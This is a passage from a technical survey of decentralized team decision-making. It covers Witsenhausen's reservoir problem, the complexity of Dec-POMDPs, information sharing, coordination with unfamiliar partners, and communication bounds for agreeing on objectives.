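| Manager who sees everything | 0 | 0 |

Both main conclusions hold for either sign. Witsenhausen's summary is worse than keeping both values, and the manager always reaches zero.

One of the paper's lemmas expresses the manager's belief as a function of a single member's belief and every member's private data. A member who doesn't have all those data can't use the function. The manager's problem can still be useful, because its cost is a lower limit on the team's cost.

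### Separate plans for each agent

In *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming* (April 2026), Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi also want agents to plan over actions instead of functions. They give each agent its own planning problem, with the other agents' policies fixed at their best responses. Each agent keeps one belief about the state and the other agents' private data, based on everything it knows, and a second belief based only on common information.

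They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for person-by-person optimality and say this settles a problem open since 1971. Months earlier, Telsang and colleagues, including Charalambous and Djouadi, had written that Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample still made longer delays a challenge for methods based on static teams.

The new result is weaker than both what Malikopoulos claimed and what the coordinator achieves, because a person-by-person optimal policy is not always team-optimal, as the example of the two radio channels showed. Each agent's private belief also depends on the other agents' policies, so the agents cannot solve their planning problems independently.

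The coordinator's method can still work when the agents have no common information, although Charalambous and colleagues object that it fails in that case. In the coin game without messages, the coordinator sees nothing and still finds the best pair of prescriptions. However, it can't reduce its search by treating different values of the common information separately, so it has to search over complete policies. Charalambous and colleagues are right that the coordinator searches over functions, as Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge, but this search finds a team-optimal policy.

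### How much a better-informed coordinator has to send

In *Coordination Complexity*, Wu and colleagues (2015) study a coordinator who sees everyone's private data and broadcasts a message to the agents, each of whom knows only part of the problem. They define coordination complexity as the least information the message must contain for the agents to reach a nearly optimal joint solution.

In the coin game, the coordinator needs to broadcast only one bit, even though the agents hold two private bits between them. It broadcasts 1 if both private bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 always picks 0, and agent 2 picks the broadcast number.

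In Varaiya and Walrand's reservoir, the coordinator would have to send the early agent a real number with unlimited precision to bring the cost to exactly zero, but one or two bits give most of the benefit. The early agent already expects $a$ to be $b/2$, so the coordinator can send one bit to indicate whether $a$ is above or below that. The early agent then releases about 0.69 more or less than $1.5b$, depending on the bit, and the team's cost falls from 0.1875 to 0.068. The late agent knows $a$ and $b$, so it can work out the bit for itself. With two bits, the coordinator can distinguish four ranges for the error in the early agent's guess, which lowers the cost to about 0.022.

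## How does missing information affect the computation of a joint policy?

A few bits can be enough for a team to act well, but someone still has to work out which bits to send and how the agents should use them. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives an extreme case: in some games, two agents can coordinate perfectly by exchanging only three bits, but any fast algorithm that always finds a perfect protocol will sometimes produce one that is exponentially longer, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So a good decentralised policy can exist but be too hard to compute. Sharing information often makes finding one easier, even when the agents could have acted well without it.

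### A billion joint policies in four steps

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) defines an agent's policy as a map from each sequence of observations it might have made to an action. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and act four times. Each agent acts once before observing anything, and then after one, two and three observations, so its policy covers $1+2+4+8 = 15$ histories. With two possible actions for each history, an agent has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ policies, and the team has $2^{30}$ joint policies, or about a billion. A fifth step raises the team's total to $2^{62}$, or about 4.6 billion billion.

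If the agents share every observation immediately, the number of joint policies goes up. The team then has four joint actions and 85 joint histories, which makes $4^{85}$ joint policies, or about $10^{51}$. Yet the problem is far easier, because a planner can start at the last step, choose the best joint action for each history separately, and work backwards. This takes $85 \times 4 = 340$ evaluations.

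If the agents don't share information, the planner can't choose an action for each history separately. Agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 will do, but agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 has seen. Agent 2's action after each of its own histories also has to suit every history that agent 1 might have had.

### Four levels of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

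| Class | Problems in it | A complete planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time (a fixed power of the problem's size) | One planner that sees the state |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | A discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory | One planner with incomplete observations |
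| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time | Two or more agents with different observations |

The last row is the Dec-POMDP over a fixed number of steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that this problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. P and NEXP are known to be different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P equals NP. Solving it exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. For a single planner with incomplete observations, known methods take only exponential time.

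The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor. There are a few types of tile, with rules about which types may lie next to each other, and a fixed type for one corner. Two agents each learn one randomly chosen position, but not the other's, and each names a tile for its position. The team pays a penalty in any of these cases:

- The positions are the same and the tiles differ.
- The positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit together.
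- The first agent has the corner and names the wrong tile.

On a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, 40 coin flips can choose both agents' positions. But because neither agent knows which square the other was asked about, each needs a plan that assigns a tile to every one of the 1,048,576 squares, and the two plans have to agree. The agents can always avoid the penalty only if a correct tiling of the whole floor exists, and deciding whether one does is NEXP-complete. If they could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit those positions.

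This proof also applies to safety. If the penalty stands for a forbidden outcome, deciding whether some joint policy avoids it on every possible run is as hard as finding the best average reward. For some distributed systems that run indefinitely, no algorithm can decide whether a safe design exists.

### Witsenhausen's problem with whole numbers

Witsenhausen's counterexample has only two agents and two actions, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a discrete version of it is NP-complete. In this version, the starting level, the noise and the actions are whole numbers, and the probabilities of the levels and the noise are part of the input. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) proves that even a rough approximation is hard.

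Olshevsky constructs reservoir problems in which the first agent must, in effect, colour a network. Suppose the water may start at 100 or 140, and the gauge may be off by 20 in either direction. If the first agent leaves both levels alone, a reading of 120 could mean either, and moving both by the same amount creates the same ambiguity. Errors by the second agent carry such a large penalty that the team must avoid them altogether, so the first agent must move the two levels by different amounts. Each starting level is a point in the network, each pair of levels that the noise could confuse is a link, and each amount of movement is a colour. Linked points need different colours, and colours that represent larger moves carry larger penalties.

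With $n$ equally likely starting levels and at most $n^2$ equally likely noise values, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, unless P = NP. When $n$ is 100, $n^{1.9}$ is about 6,300. Olshevsky also gives a polynomial-time method that comes within a factor of $n^{11}$ of the optimum in these cases.

As Olshevsky points out, such results have no implications for the original Gaussian problem. In the Gaussian cases that Grover and colleagues computed, simple policies stayed within a modest factor of the optimum. The discrete problem is hard because the noise can be designed to confuse particular pairs of levels. Both problems become trivial if the second agent also knows the starting level.

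### Only free messages remove the difficulty

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) compares how hard it is to plan for teams with different sensors and different message costs:

| What the team observes | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents' observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
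| Their observations together leave some doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

When sending messages carries no penalty, each agent may as well send everything it sees, and the team can plan as a single agent. When messages can carry a penalty, the worst case includes teams for which the penalty is too high for any message to be worth sending, so the problem is no easier than it is without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, likewise found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems they studied.

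The bottom row of the table shows that less information can make planning easier. Switching off every sensor lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP to NP, though the team usually performs worse. Planning is hardest when agents know different things. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief about the state.

### What partial sharing buys

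Full sharing still leaves a PSPACE-complete problem if the observations are poor. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, therefore combine sharing with a requirement that the agents' observations, taken together, are informative. If $b$ and $b'$ are two different beliefs about the state, and $\mathbb{O}$ is the matrix that gives the probability of each joint observation in each state, they require

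$$\|\mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. In words, states that differ have to look different on average. A sensor that shows the true state with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise a random one, meets the condition.

Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximately person-by-person optimal policy is PSPACE-hard if either information sharing or informative observations are missing. With both, they can find one in quasi-polynomial time for several patterns of sharing, such as when agents share everything after one step, or when one agent shares immediately and the other a step later. Quasi-polynomial means roughly $n^{\log n}$, which lies between polynomial and exponential. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$ and $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. The result is a large improvement in theory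 but doesn't guarantee a practical method.

Their method builds on the common-information approach, in which an imaginary coordinator plans using what all the agents know. Sharing alone doesn't reduce the amount of data. With four joint observations and four joint actions, agents who remember everything can have at least $16^9$, or about 69 billion, combinations of common and private data by the tenth step. But once most of the data are common, the coordinator can discard older data. If observations are informative, recent ones soon outweigh the team's earlier beliefs, so a short window of common data is almost as good as the full record.

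The same approach works for agents that must learn how the system behaves, and the number of trials they need is also quasi-polynomial. But the exponent in the bound contains $\gamma^{-4}$, so halving $\gamma$ makes the exponent more than 16 times as large.

Finding a team-optimal policy requires further conditions. At each step, the coordinator has to choose the best rules for all the agents together, which is NP-hard even for two. Liu and Zhang list three structures that make this choice tractable:

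- Only one agent affects the state at each step, and the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent.
- The agents form a hierarchy in which each knows all the private data of those below it.
- The whole system splits into separate parts, one per agent.

The theorem about team-optimal policies for teams that share everything after one step relies on the last structure, which leaves the agents little to coordinate.

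*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) gives a weaker condition for a single planner, and therefore for a team that shares everything. The condition is that, whatever the state, someone could guess it from one observation with probability at least $\rho$. If $\rho$ is one half, the probability that at least one of ten successive guesses is right is about 99.9%. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess and discard what came before. An engineer can compute the best $\rho$ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

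### Learning what to communicate

So far the pattern of sharing has been fixed. Liu and colleagues study teams that also learn what to tell one another. At each step, the agents share some data under a fixed baseline pattern, choose what else to share, and then act. The team maximises its reward minus a penalty for the extra sharing.

They sort these problems using only the baseline's information structure. If that structure is non-classical, finding a nearly team-optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even when the agents' joint observations are informative. In the proof, one agent has a hard planning problem and poor observations. Its teammates have better observations, but these don't help if the penalty for sending messages is high enough.

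If the baseline is partially nested, extra messages can still spoil it, as in the LQG examples of You and Zhang. Liu and colleagues prevent this with conditions much like You and Zhang's, and show how hard the problem becomes when a team meets all of them but one:

| Condition | Difficulty if only this one fails |
|---|---|
| Agents decide what to share using only common information | NP-hard |
| Agents never share or reuse an action that has no effect on the state | NP-hard |
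| Any change in the probabilities of the states changes what the other agents are likely to observe | PSPACE-hard |

The first condition lets agents share private data but not use it to decide *which* items to share, because that decision would itself be a hard team problem.

For teams that meet the conditions, Liu and colleagues convert the problem into one that Liu and Zhang's method can solve:

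1. They split each step in two, one for messages and one for actions, so that choosing a message becomes an ordinary decision.
2. They add some past actions to the common information. These are actions that affected the state and that everyone could already work out from common data and the agreed policy.
3. They plan backwards, using only a recent window of the common information.
4. They translate the result back into a policy for the original team, whose members recompute the added actions instead of observing them.

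Adding the actions makes the coordinator's belief independent of the agents' earlier policies, without raising the best achievable reward. Without the added actions, the planner might have to consider every possible past policy. The procedure takes quasi-polynomial time for eight patterns of baseline sharing, some of which need extra structure like that in Liu and Zhang's list. In four of the eight, agents share their actions late or not at all, cases that Liu and Zhang's original method could not handle in general.

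Liu and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on two small standard problems, with 20 random seeds each. In one, two agents have to work out which of two doors hides a tiger. In the other, two robots try to meet on a three-by-three grid. The baseline was sharing everything after one step, so even the teams with no extra messages shared a lot. The table shows average total reward minus message costs:

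| Problem and number of steps | No extra messages | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Tiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Reducing the penalty for messages helped in both problems, and Liu and colleagues conclude that communication is beneficial. But on the grid with ten steps, the team that shared everything did much worse than the team with no extra messages. The learning algorithm must have missed better policies, perhaps because full sharing gave it more histories to explore. Rewards are never negative, so the fully sharing team could have followed its four-step policy, done anything for the last six steps, and still averaged at least 0.48.

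### Are typical problems this hard?

These hardness results all concern the worst case, which engineers rarely meet. Dobson and colleagues note that people solve many NP-hard problems efficiently in practice, because real problems have more structure than the worst cases. Learning agents also do well on many cooperative games that researchers model as Dec-POMDPs.

Success on those games is weak evidence that agents can handle problems where they must infer what is hidden from them. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents on 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks, including the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. They compared agents with memory to agents that reacted only to their current observation. Memory was necessary for high rewards in only 43% of the scenarios. In many of the others, agents could score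 well without inferring hidden information. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

Removing randomness from a problem doesn't necessarily make it easy either. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) studies systems in which nothing is random once the starting state is fixed. If the agents don't know that state, the number of joint histories can still grow exponentially. The paper's method handles large problems by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which may be worse than the best joint policy, as when both agents stay on radio channel B.

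Methods for solving Dec-POMDPs directly have nevertheless improved a lot. According to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007), earlier exact methods could handle only two agents and usually fewer than four steps. The paper's method cut the time needed to solve a four-step tiger problem from a few hours to 72 seconds. Koops and colleagues later gave up exactness and found policies for up to 100 steps of a standard box-pushing problem. Their agents use only their most recent observations, which keeps the policies short.

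To judge how good these policies were, Koops and colleagues also calculated what the team could achieve if someone periodically revealed the state to everyone. This easier problem gives an upper limit on the real team's reward, and their box-pushing policies came within 1% of it. Finding a policy with a guaranteed small gap is also NEXP-hard in general, but an engineer can try this method on a particular system and see how large the gap is.

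## What must an agent know about the other agents' policies and goals?

Every method described so far for finding a good joint policy gives each agent its part of one plan. In what Malikopoulos calls the designer's approach, which goes back to Witsenhausen, a designer chooses all the policies before the team starts, knowing the system and its statistics but seeing no data. Agents built separately by strangers may not share a plan, a model of the system or even a goal.

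### One reading, three beliefs

In a static team, the other agents' policies affect what an agent should do but not what it should believe about the world.

This changes as soon as another agent's action affects what it sees. In Witsenhausen's reservoir, the second agent reads $y$ and has to estimate the water level $x_1$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x_1 \mid y) \;\propto\; \varphi(y - x_1)\; p_{\gamma_1}(x_1).$$

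The first factor is the density of the gauge's noise. The second is the distribution of the water after pumping, which depends on the first agent's policy $\gamma_1$.

Suppose the gauge reads 2, with $\sigma = 5$ as before. If the first agent always leaves the water at $+5$ or $-5$, the second should be almost certain that the level is $+5$. If the first agent removes only 4.2% of the deviation, the best estimate of the level is 1.92. If it removes 95.8%, the best estimate is 0.08, because nearly all of the reading must be noise.

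A single controller with perfect memory avoids this problem. It remembers its own actions, so it can allow for their effects without considering the policy that produced them. Control theorists call this the separation between estimation and control, and Malikopoulos attributes much of the difficulty of team problems to the lack of this separation.

### What a mismatch costs

Each of those three policies has a matching reply. Against two levels, the second agent should release 5 or −5 according to the sign of its reading. Against the two linear policies it should release 95.8% or 4.2% of the reading. With $k = 0.2$, the expected costs of all the combinations are:

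| First agent's policy | Second releases ±5 | Second releases 95.8% | Second releases 4.2% | Second releases the whole reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels at ±5 | **0.40** | 1.37 | 23.36 | 1.40 |
| Removes 4.2% | 10.54 | **0.96** | 21.08 | 1.00 |
| Removes 95.8% | 25.62 | 1.84 | **0.96** | 1.92 |

The bold entries are the matched pairs, and both mismatches have a higher cost than either of them. If the first agent signals with two levels and the second expects almost no pumping, the cost is 1.37. Of this, 0.40 comes from the first agent's effort to make the water easy to read, but the second agent still misses by as much as if there had been no signal. In the reverse case, the cost is 10.54, because the second agent rounds every reading to 5 or −5 when the water could be at any level.

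The better plan is also riskier for an agent that is unsure of its partner. If the second agent must choose between the first two replies, and thinks the first agent either uses two levels or removes 4.2%, it should choose the reply suited to two levels only if it is at least 91% sure that the first agent uses them.

The two linear pairs are equally good, so agents who look for the best linear policy need a shared rule for breaking ties, as in the coin game. If each agent picks a pair at random, the average cost is 6.2.

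The second agent can use the reply in the last column without knowing the first agent's policy. Releasing the whole reading leaves an average squared error of 1 whatever the first agent does, and no other reply guarantees a smaller error against every policy. If the first agent knows that the second will do this, it should leave the water alone, which gives a total cost of 1. The best known matched pair of policies has a total cost of about 0.167, so most of what the team can gain depends on an agreement about policies.

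### Partners who have never met

According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), researchers have studied teams without such an agreement since at least 2005, when Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem now called ad hoc teamwork. Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. In ad hoc teamwork, an engineer builds one agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the main assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the engineer has no control over the teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively. If the engineer has a list of possible teammate types, much of the agent's job is to infer which type it has met.

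The agent may not need to know its teammate's whole policy. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. Each convention corresponds to a set of policies, and a flexible policy can belong to several sets, as a bilingual speaker can use English or French. To find the conventions, the method trains a group of agents and records how well each performs with every other. The reservoir table is a small example of such a record, with costs in place of rewards. Telling the second agent which of the three rows applies takes two bits, far fewer than describing a function that covers every possible starting level.

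The second agent could also learn the convention by watching. Suppose the two agents face a fresh reservoir every day and the first never changes its policy. If the first agent uses two levels, the readings cluster around 5 and −5, and five readings are typically enough to make the odds about 100 to 1 against the nearest alternative.

This fails if the first agent is adapting too. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even when some fixed strategy is guaranteed to win that partner's cooperation. Suppose two agents are choosing radio channels. One possible partner uses channel A forever if you choose A on the first day, and otherwise picks at random forever. Another does the same with channel B. Either is easy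 to work with if you know which one you have, but if you don't, your first choice permanently prevents reliable coordination with one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally, which would exclude partners as unforgiving as these.

Zero-shot coordination is a related line of research on how to train agents to cooperate with strangers from the start. The usual test is cross-play, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines as the expected reward when agents from separate runs of the same training method work together. A stricter version pairs agents trained by different methods. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) recounts that agents trained together on the card game Hanabi score well with each other but fail with partners trained separately.

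Other-Play, a training method from 2020, removes some arbitrary conventions. Suppose two agents each choose one of five radio channels and receive a penalty of 1 if their choices differ. If their choices match, there is no penalty on four of the channels, which differ only in their labels, and a penalty of 0.2 on the fifth, which is recognisably different. Agents trained together settle on one of the four, but two agents from separate runs will agree only a quarter of the time, for an average penalty of 0.75. Other-Play trains each agent with a copy of itself whose labels for the four have been shuffled. Choosing any of the four then brings an average penalty of 0.75, so the agent learns to use the fifth. Agents from every run learn this same choice and receive a penalty of 0.2 when paired, though a team that could agree in advance would receive none.

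Without the fifth channel, Other-Play would have no option for the agents to agree on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies this case with a task where two independently trained agents must pick the same card without talking. Agents that can see what the other is attending to converge on a card during the run, using attention as a signal that a stranger can read in place of a prior agreement.

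Off-belief learning instead limits how much agents read into one another's actions. At the first level, an agent takes past actions only for their literal content, and agents at later levels interpret more. The second agent at the reservoir does something similar when it releases the full amount its gauge shows. It treats the reading as a measurement and ignores what the first agent may have meant by the level.

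Engineers can also train an agent with many different partners. *ROTATE* (2025) looks for the partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of what a better-suited agent could achieve, and trains the agent with them. If the second agent can choose only from the table, it minimizes its largest shortfall by releasing 95.8% of its reading. That shortfall is 0.96, compared with 1.00 for releasing the whole reading and more than 20 for the other two replies. *ROTATE* restricts the search to competent partners, because otherwise it may produce partners who do badly with everyone and from whom the agent can learn nothing.

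### Designers who know only their own part

The agents may also lack a common model. Farokhi, Langbort and Johansson (2011), in *Optimal Structured Static State-Feedback Control Design with Limited Model Information*, study systems whose parts belong to different owners, such as companies in a supply chain that keep their inventories and processes private. Each owner designs one controller. Everyone knows which parts can affect which, and what the common cost is, but not the strength of the effects on other people's parts. Part $i$ changes according to

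$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j(k) + B_i\,u_i(k),$$

and its designer knows only $B_i$ and the numbers $A_{ij}$ in its own row. The controller can measure the current state of every part that affects it, and its actions can move its own part in any direction.

One policy needs nothing more. The controller calculates where its part is heading and cancels the movement exactly:

$$u_i = -B_i^{-1}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

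This is called deadbeat control, and it brings the whole system to its target in one step. If the cost is the sum of squared states and actions, and one unit of action moves a state by $b$, the cost of deadbeat control is at most $1 + 1/b^2$ times the optimum for a designer who knows everything. Cancelling a deviation of size $r$ adds $r^2/b^2$ to the cost, while under any controller the squared action and the squared remaining deviation add up to at least $r^2/(1+b^2)$. When $b = 1$, not knowing the other parts at most doubles the cost.

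For example, suppose water from one reservoir is about to raise a second by 10. Deadbeat control pumps out all 10, for a penalty of 100. If the second reservoir feeds nothing else and drains by itself the next day, pumping out only 5 and tolerating the rest would reduce the penalty to 50. A designer who does not know how strongly the second reservoir affects its neighbours can't risk this, because the 5 left behind might do much more damage downstream.

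Cédric Langbort and Jean-Charles Delvenne showed that deadbeat control is the best method for designers who share no model information. Farokhi and colleagues extend the result to a much larger class of systems, as long as every part can affect some other part. If some parts affect nothing, their designers can use another method that performs better than deadbeat control in some systems and has the same worst-case ratio.

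Sharing some of the model may not improve the worst case either. Farokhi and colleagues prove that when every part can affect every other, no method has a better worst-case ratio than deadbeat control unless every designer knows the whole model. *Optimal Control Design under Limited Model Information for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2012) studies designers who know their own part exactly and have statistics about the rest, such as the means and variances of its parameters. This suits a power grid where engineers have measured the lines accurately but the loads vary at random. The designers can aim for good average performance instead of preparing for every possible neighbour.

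Deadbeat control also works without knowledge of the other controllers' policies. In this noiseless model, part $i$ reaches its target at the next step even if every other controller misbehaves, because their actions take a step to affect part $i$. This guarantee holds only if the controller has accurate measurements from its neighbours and enough power to cancel whatever effects they have. An older approach, in which each designer ignores the connections and optimises its own part, lacks this protection. Farokhi and colleagues note that it works when the connections are weak but may not even guarantee stability as they grow stronger.

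### Large teams of similar agents

An agent in a team of thousands can't track every other agent, but it may not need to if the agents are alike. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2026) considers $N$ agents that observe the same hidden state through separate sensors of the same quality. They affect the state and the cost only through the proportion of agents that take each action. In the limit of infinitely many agents, individual randomness averages out, and the team needs only one policy for all its agents.

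The agents generally have to randomise. Suppose half of them should use channel A and half channel B. If identical agents with identical observations follow the same deterministic rule, they will all choose the same channel. If each agent tosses a coin, a team of 10,000 will usually come within about 50 of an even split. With two agents, the coin tosses fail half the time, so it is better to give them different policies. Bayraktar and Kara prove that agents that randomise their actions gain nothing from also choosing at random among policies.

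Using the shared policy in a team of $N$ agents raises the cost by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps over which agents remember and act. With moderate constants (one half each for how strongly the state depends on the past and how strongly observations depend on the state), going from five steps to ten makes the bound about ten times as large, and the team would need about a hundred times as many agents to offset this. Earlier work by Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel gave each agent its own hidden state, so all the randomness disappeared in the limit of infinitely many agents. With a common hidden state, the team's outcome remains uncertain however large the team becomes.

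So an agent in such a team needs to know the policy the others share, but doesn't need information about each of them individually. The proportion of agents choosing each action affects the hidden state, so an agent that is wrong about the shared policy will misinterpret its own observations.

The averaging also depends on the agents' errors being independent given the hidden state. A single agent that departs from the policy changes the proportions by at most $1/N$, but if a tenth of the agents share a fault, they can shift the proportions by a tenth in a team of any size. Only proportions matter in the model, so it leaves out any harm that one agent can cause alone.

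### When the goals differ

The agents so far all want the same thing. When agents have different goals, even extra information can hurt them. Suppose two farms each have a well, and every season one of the two wells fails, with equal chances. The working well gives 100 units of water, and a farm values $w$ units at $\sqrt w$. Before the season, the farms can sign a contract to split the water equally. With the contract, each farm gets 50 units, which it values at about 7.07. Without it, each farm gets either 100 units or none, for an average value of 5, so both sign.

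Now suppose that before the farms sign, a forecaster announces which well will fail. The farm whose well will hold refuses to sign, so each farm's expected value falls to 5. The outcome is no better if only one farm sees the forecast and the other knows this. The informed farm would sign only when its own well was about to fail, so the other farm refuses, and the informed farm is worse off for having seen the forecast.

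A team that wanted the highest total value would ignore the forecast and split the water. The farms can't do this, because neither can trust the other to ignore what it knows.

An agent that knows its partner's policy can choose its reply without knowing the partner's goal. But if the policy covers only familiar situations, knowing the goal helps the agent predict what the partner will do in unfamiliar ones. The farms' contract depends on this kind of prediction.

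### How much communication agreement takes

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi tries to measure how much agents must communicate to agree on their objectives. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and may have different prior probabilities. They exchange messages until, with probability above $1-\delta$, every two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every objective.

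The agents are ideal in other ways. They reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and report honestly over a channel without errors, and everyone knows what kinds of facts the others can distinguish. Even so, Nayebi's main lower bound is that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The factor $M$ means that each additional objective can require its own conversation.

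The $N^2$ factor is less convincing. In Nayebi's hard case, the agents hold separate numbers and must agree on an estimate of their sum. Two agents need about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and Nayebi multiplies this by the number of pairs. But the pairs don't need to communicate separately. Suppose 100 agents each hold a number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average to within 0.01. Each can round its number to eight bits and send it to one agent, which can send the average back in eight bits. This takes about 1,600 bits in total, against about 33,000 if every pair communicates separately. The example therefore supports a bound that grows with $N$ rather than $N^2$. In a later post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi also treats the number of objectives as the more important limit, but there the reason is that AI agents may need to agree with people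 but not with one another.

Different starting beliefs can matter much more than the precision of the agreement. In the version published at the AAAI conference, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, raises the bound to the order of

$$M N^2\big(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' prior probabilities are. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. With $\nu = 0.1$, the first term in the brackets is about 100,000, while the second is about 7 for agreement to within 0.01. This bound covers a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and each bit of a message changes the probabilities by a limited factor. It also requires a special pattern in what the agents can initially tell apart. Nayebi gives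 a method that always reaches agreement, using at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages.

Agents with limited computing power have to learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi proves that two such agents may need at least on the order of $1/\nu$ samples to discover a difference of size $\nu$. If they disagree only about a state with a one-in-a-million probability, they may need about a million samples to notice. The definition of agreement also permits larger differences with probability $\delta$, so agents can satisfy it and still disagree about a rare disaster. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the states that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover them all.

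The post also cites a running time far greater than the number of atoms in the universe for two such agents to agree while imitating perfect reasoners. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not prove that agreement must take that long.

One reader of the post objected that AI systems could acquire most of the necessary information about human values in pretraining, when they learn from huge amounts of text. People would then only have to point to the right part of what the system had learned. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies no matter at what stage the agents acquire the bits. The reader agreed but pointed out that 30 trillion words or word fragments contain about $10^{15}$ bits, and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. The objection seems right about practical difficulty, since the bound counts bits without measuring how hard they are to acquire.

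Nayebi's agents also have an easier task than the two farms because they all report honestly and want to agree, though they may have different beliefs about how the world scores on an objective. The farms can't make a deal because they agree about which well will fail.

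## How much information does a guarantee of collective safety require?

Proving that a disaster never happens can take much more information than keeping it rare. Witsenhausen's reservoir is an example if we keep $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$ but now require the water to end exactly on target on every run.

### One level per message

Gaussian noise can produce any gauge reading from any water level. Suppose the first agent sometimes leaves the water at 5 and sometimes at −5. A reading of 4.8 almost certainly means 5, but noise of 9.8 could have produced it from −5, so any amount the second agent releases after that reading will be wrong on some run. Without a message, the first agent must therefore always leave the water at the same level. The level with the lowest cost is the target itself, which gives a cost of $k^2\sigma^2 = 1$ and makes the gauge useless.

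If the first agent can also send $R$ bits without error, it can use one level for each of the $2^R$ possible messages. It moves the water to the nearest level and sends that level's number. The final error is then zero, and the team only has to choose the levels that minimise the average squared move. Engineers know this as the quantiser problem, which is to represent a random quantity by a fixed number of values with the least average squared error (the distortion). Since $k^2\sigma^2 = 1$, the team's cost is the distortion of the best quantiser for a Gaussian quantity of variance 1:

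| Bits sent | Levels | Least cost with no error on any run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ±3.99 | 0.363 |
| 2 | ±2.26, ±7.55 | 0.118 |
| 3 | ±1.23, ±3.78, ±6.72, ±10.76 | 0.035 |

This team needs between one and two more bits than a team that reaches the same average cost by binning, because the binning team gets some of its information from the gauge.

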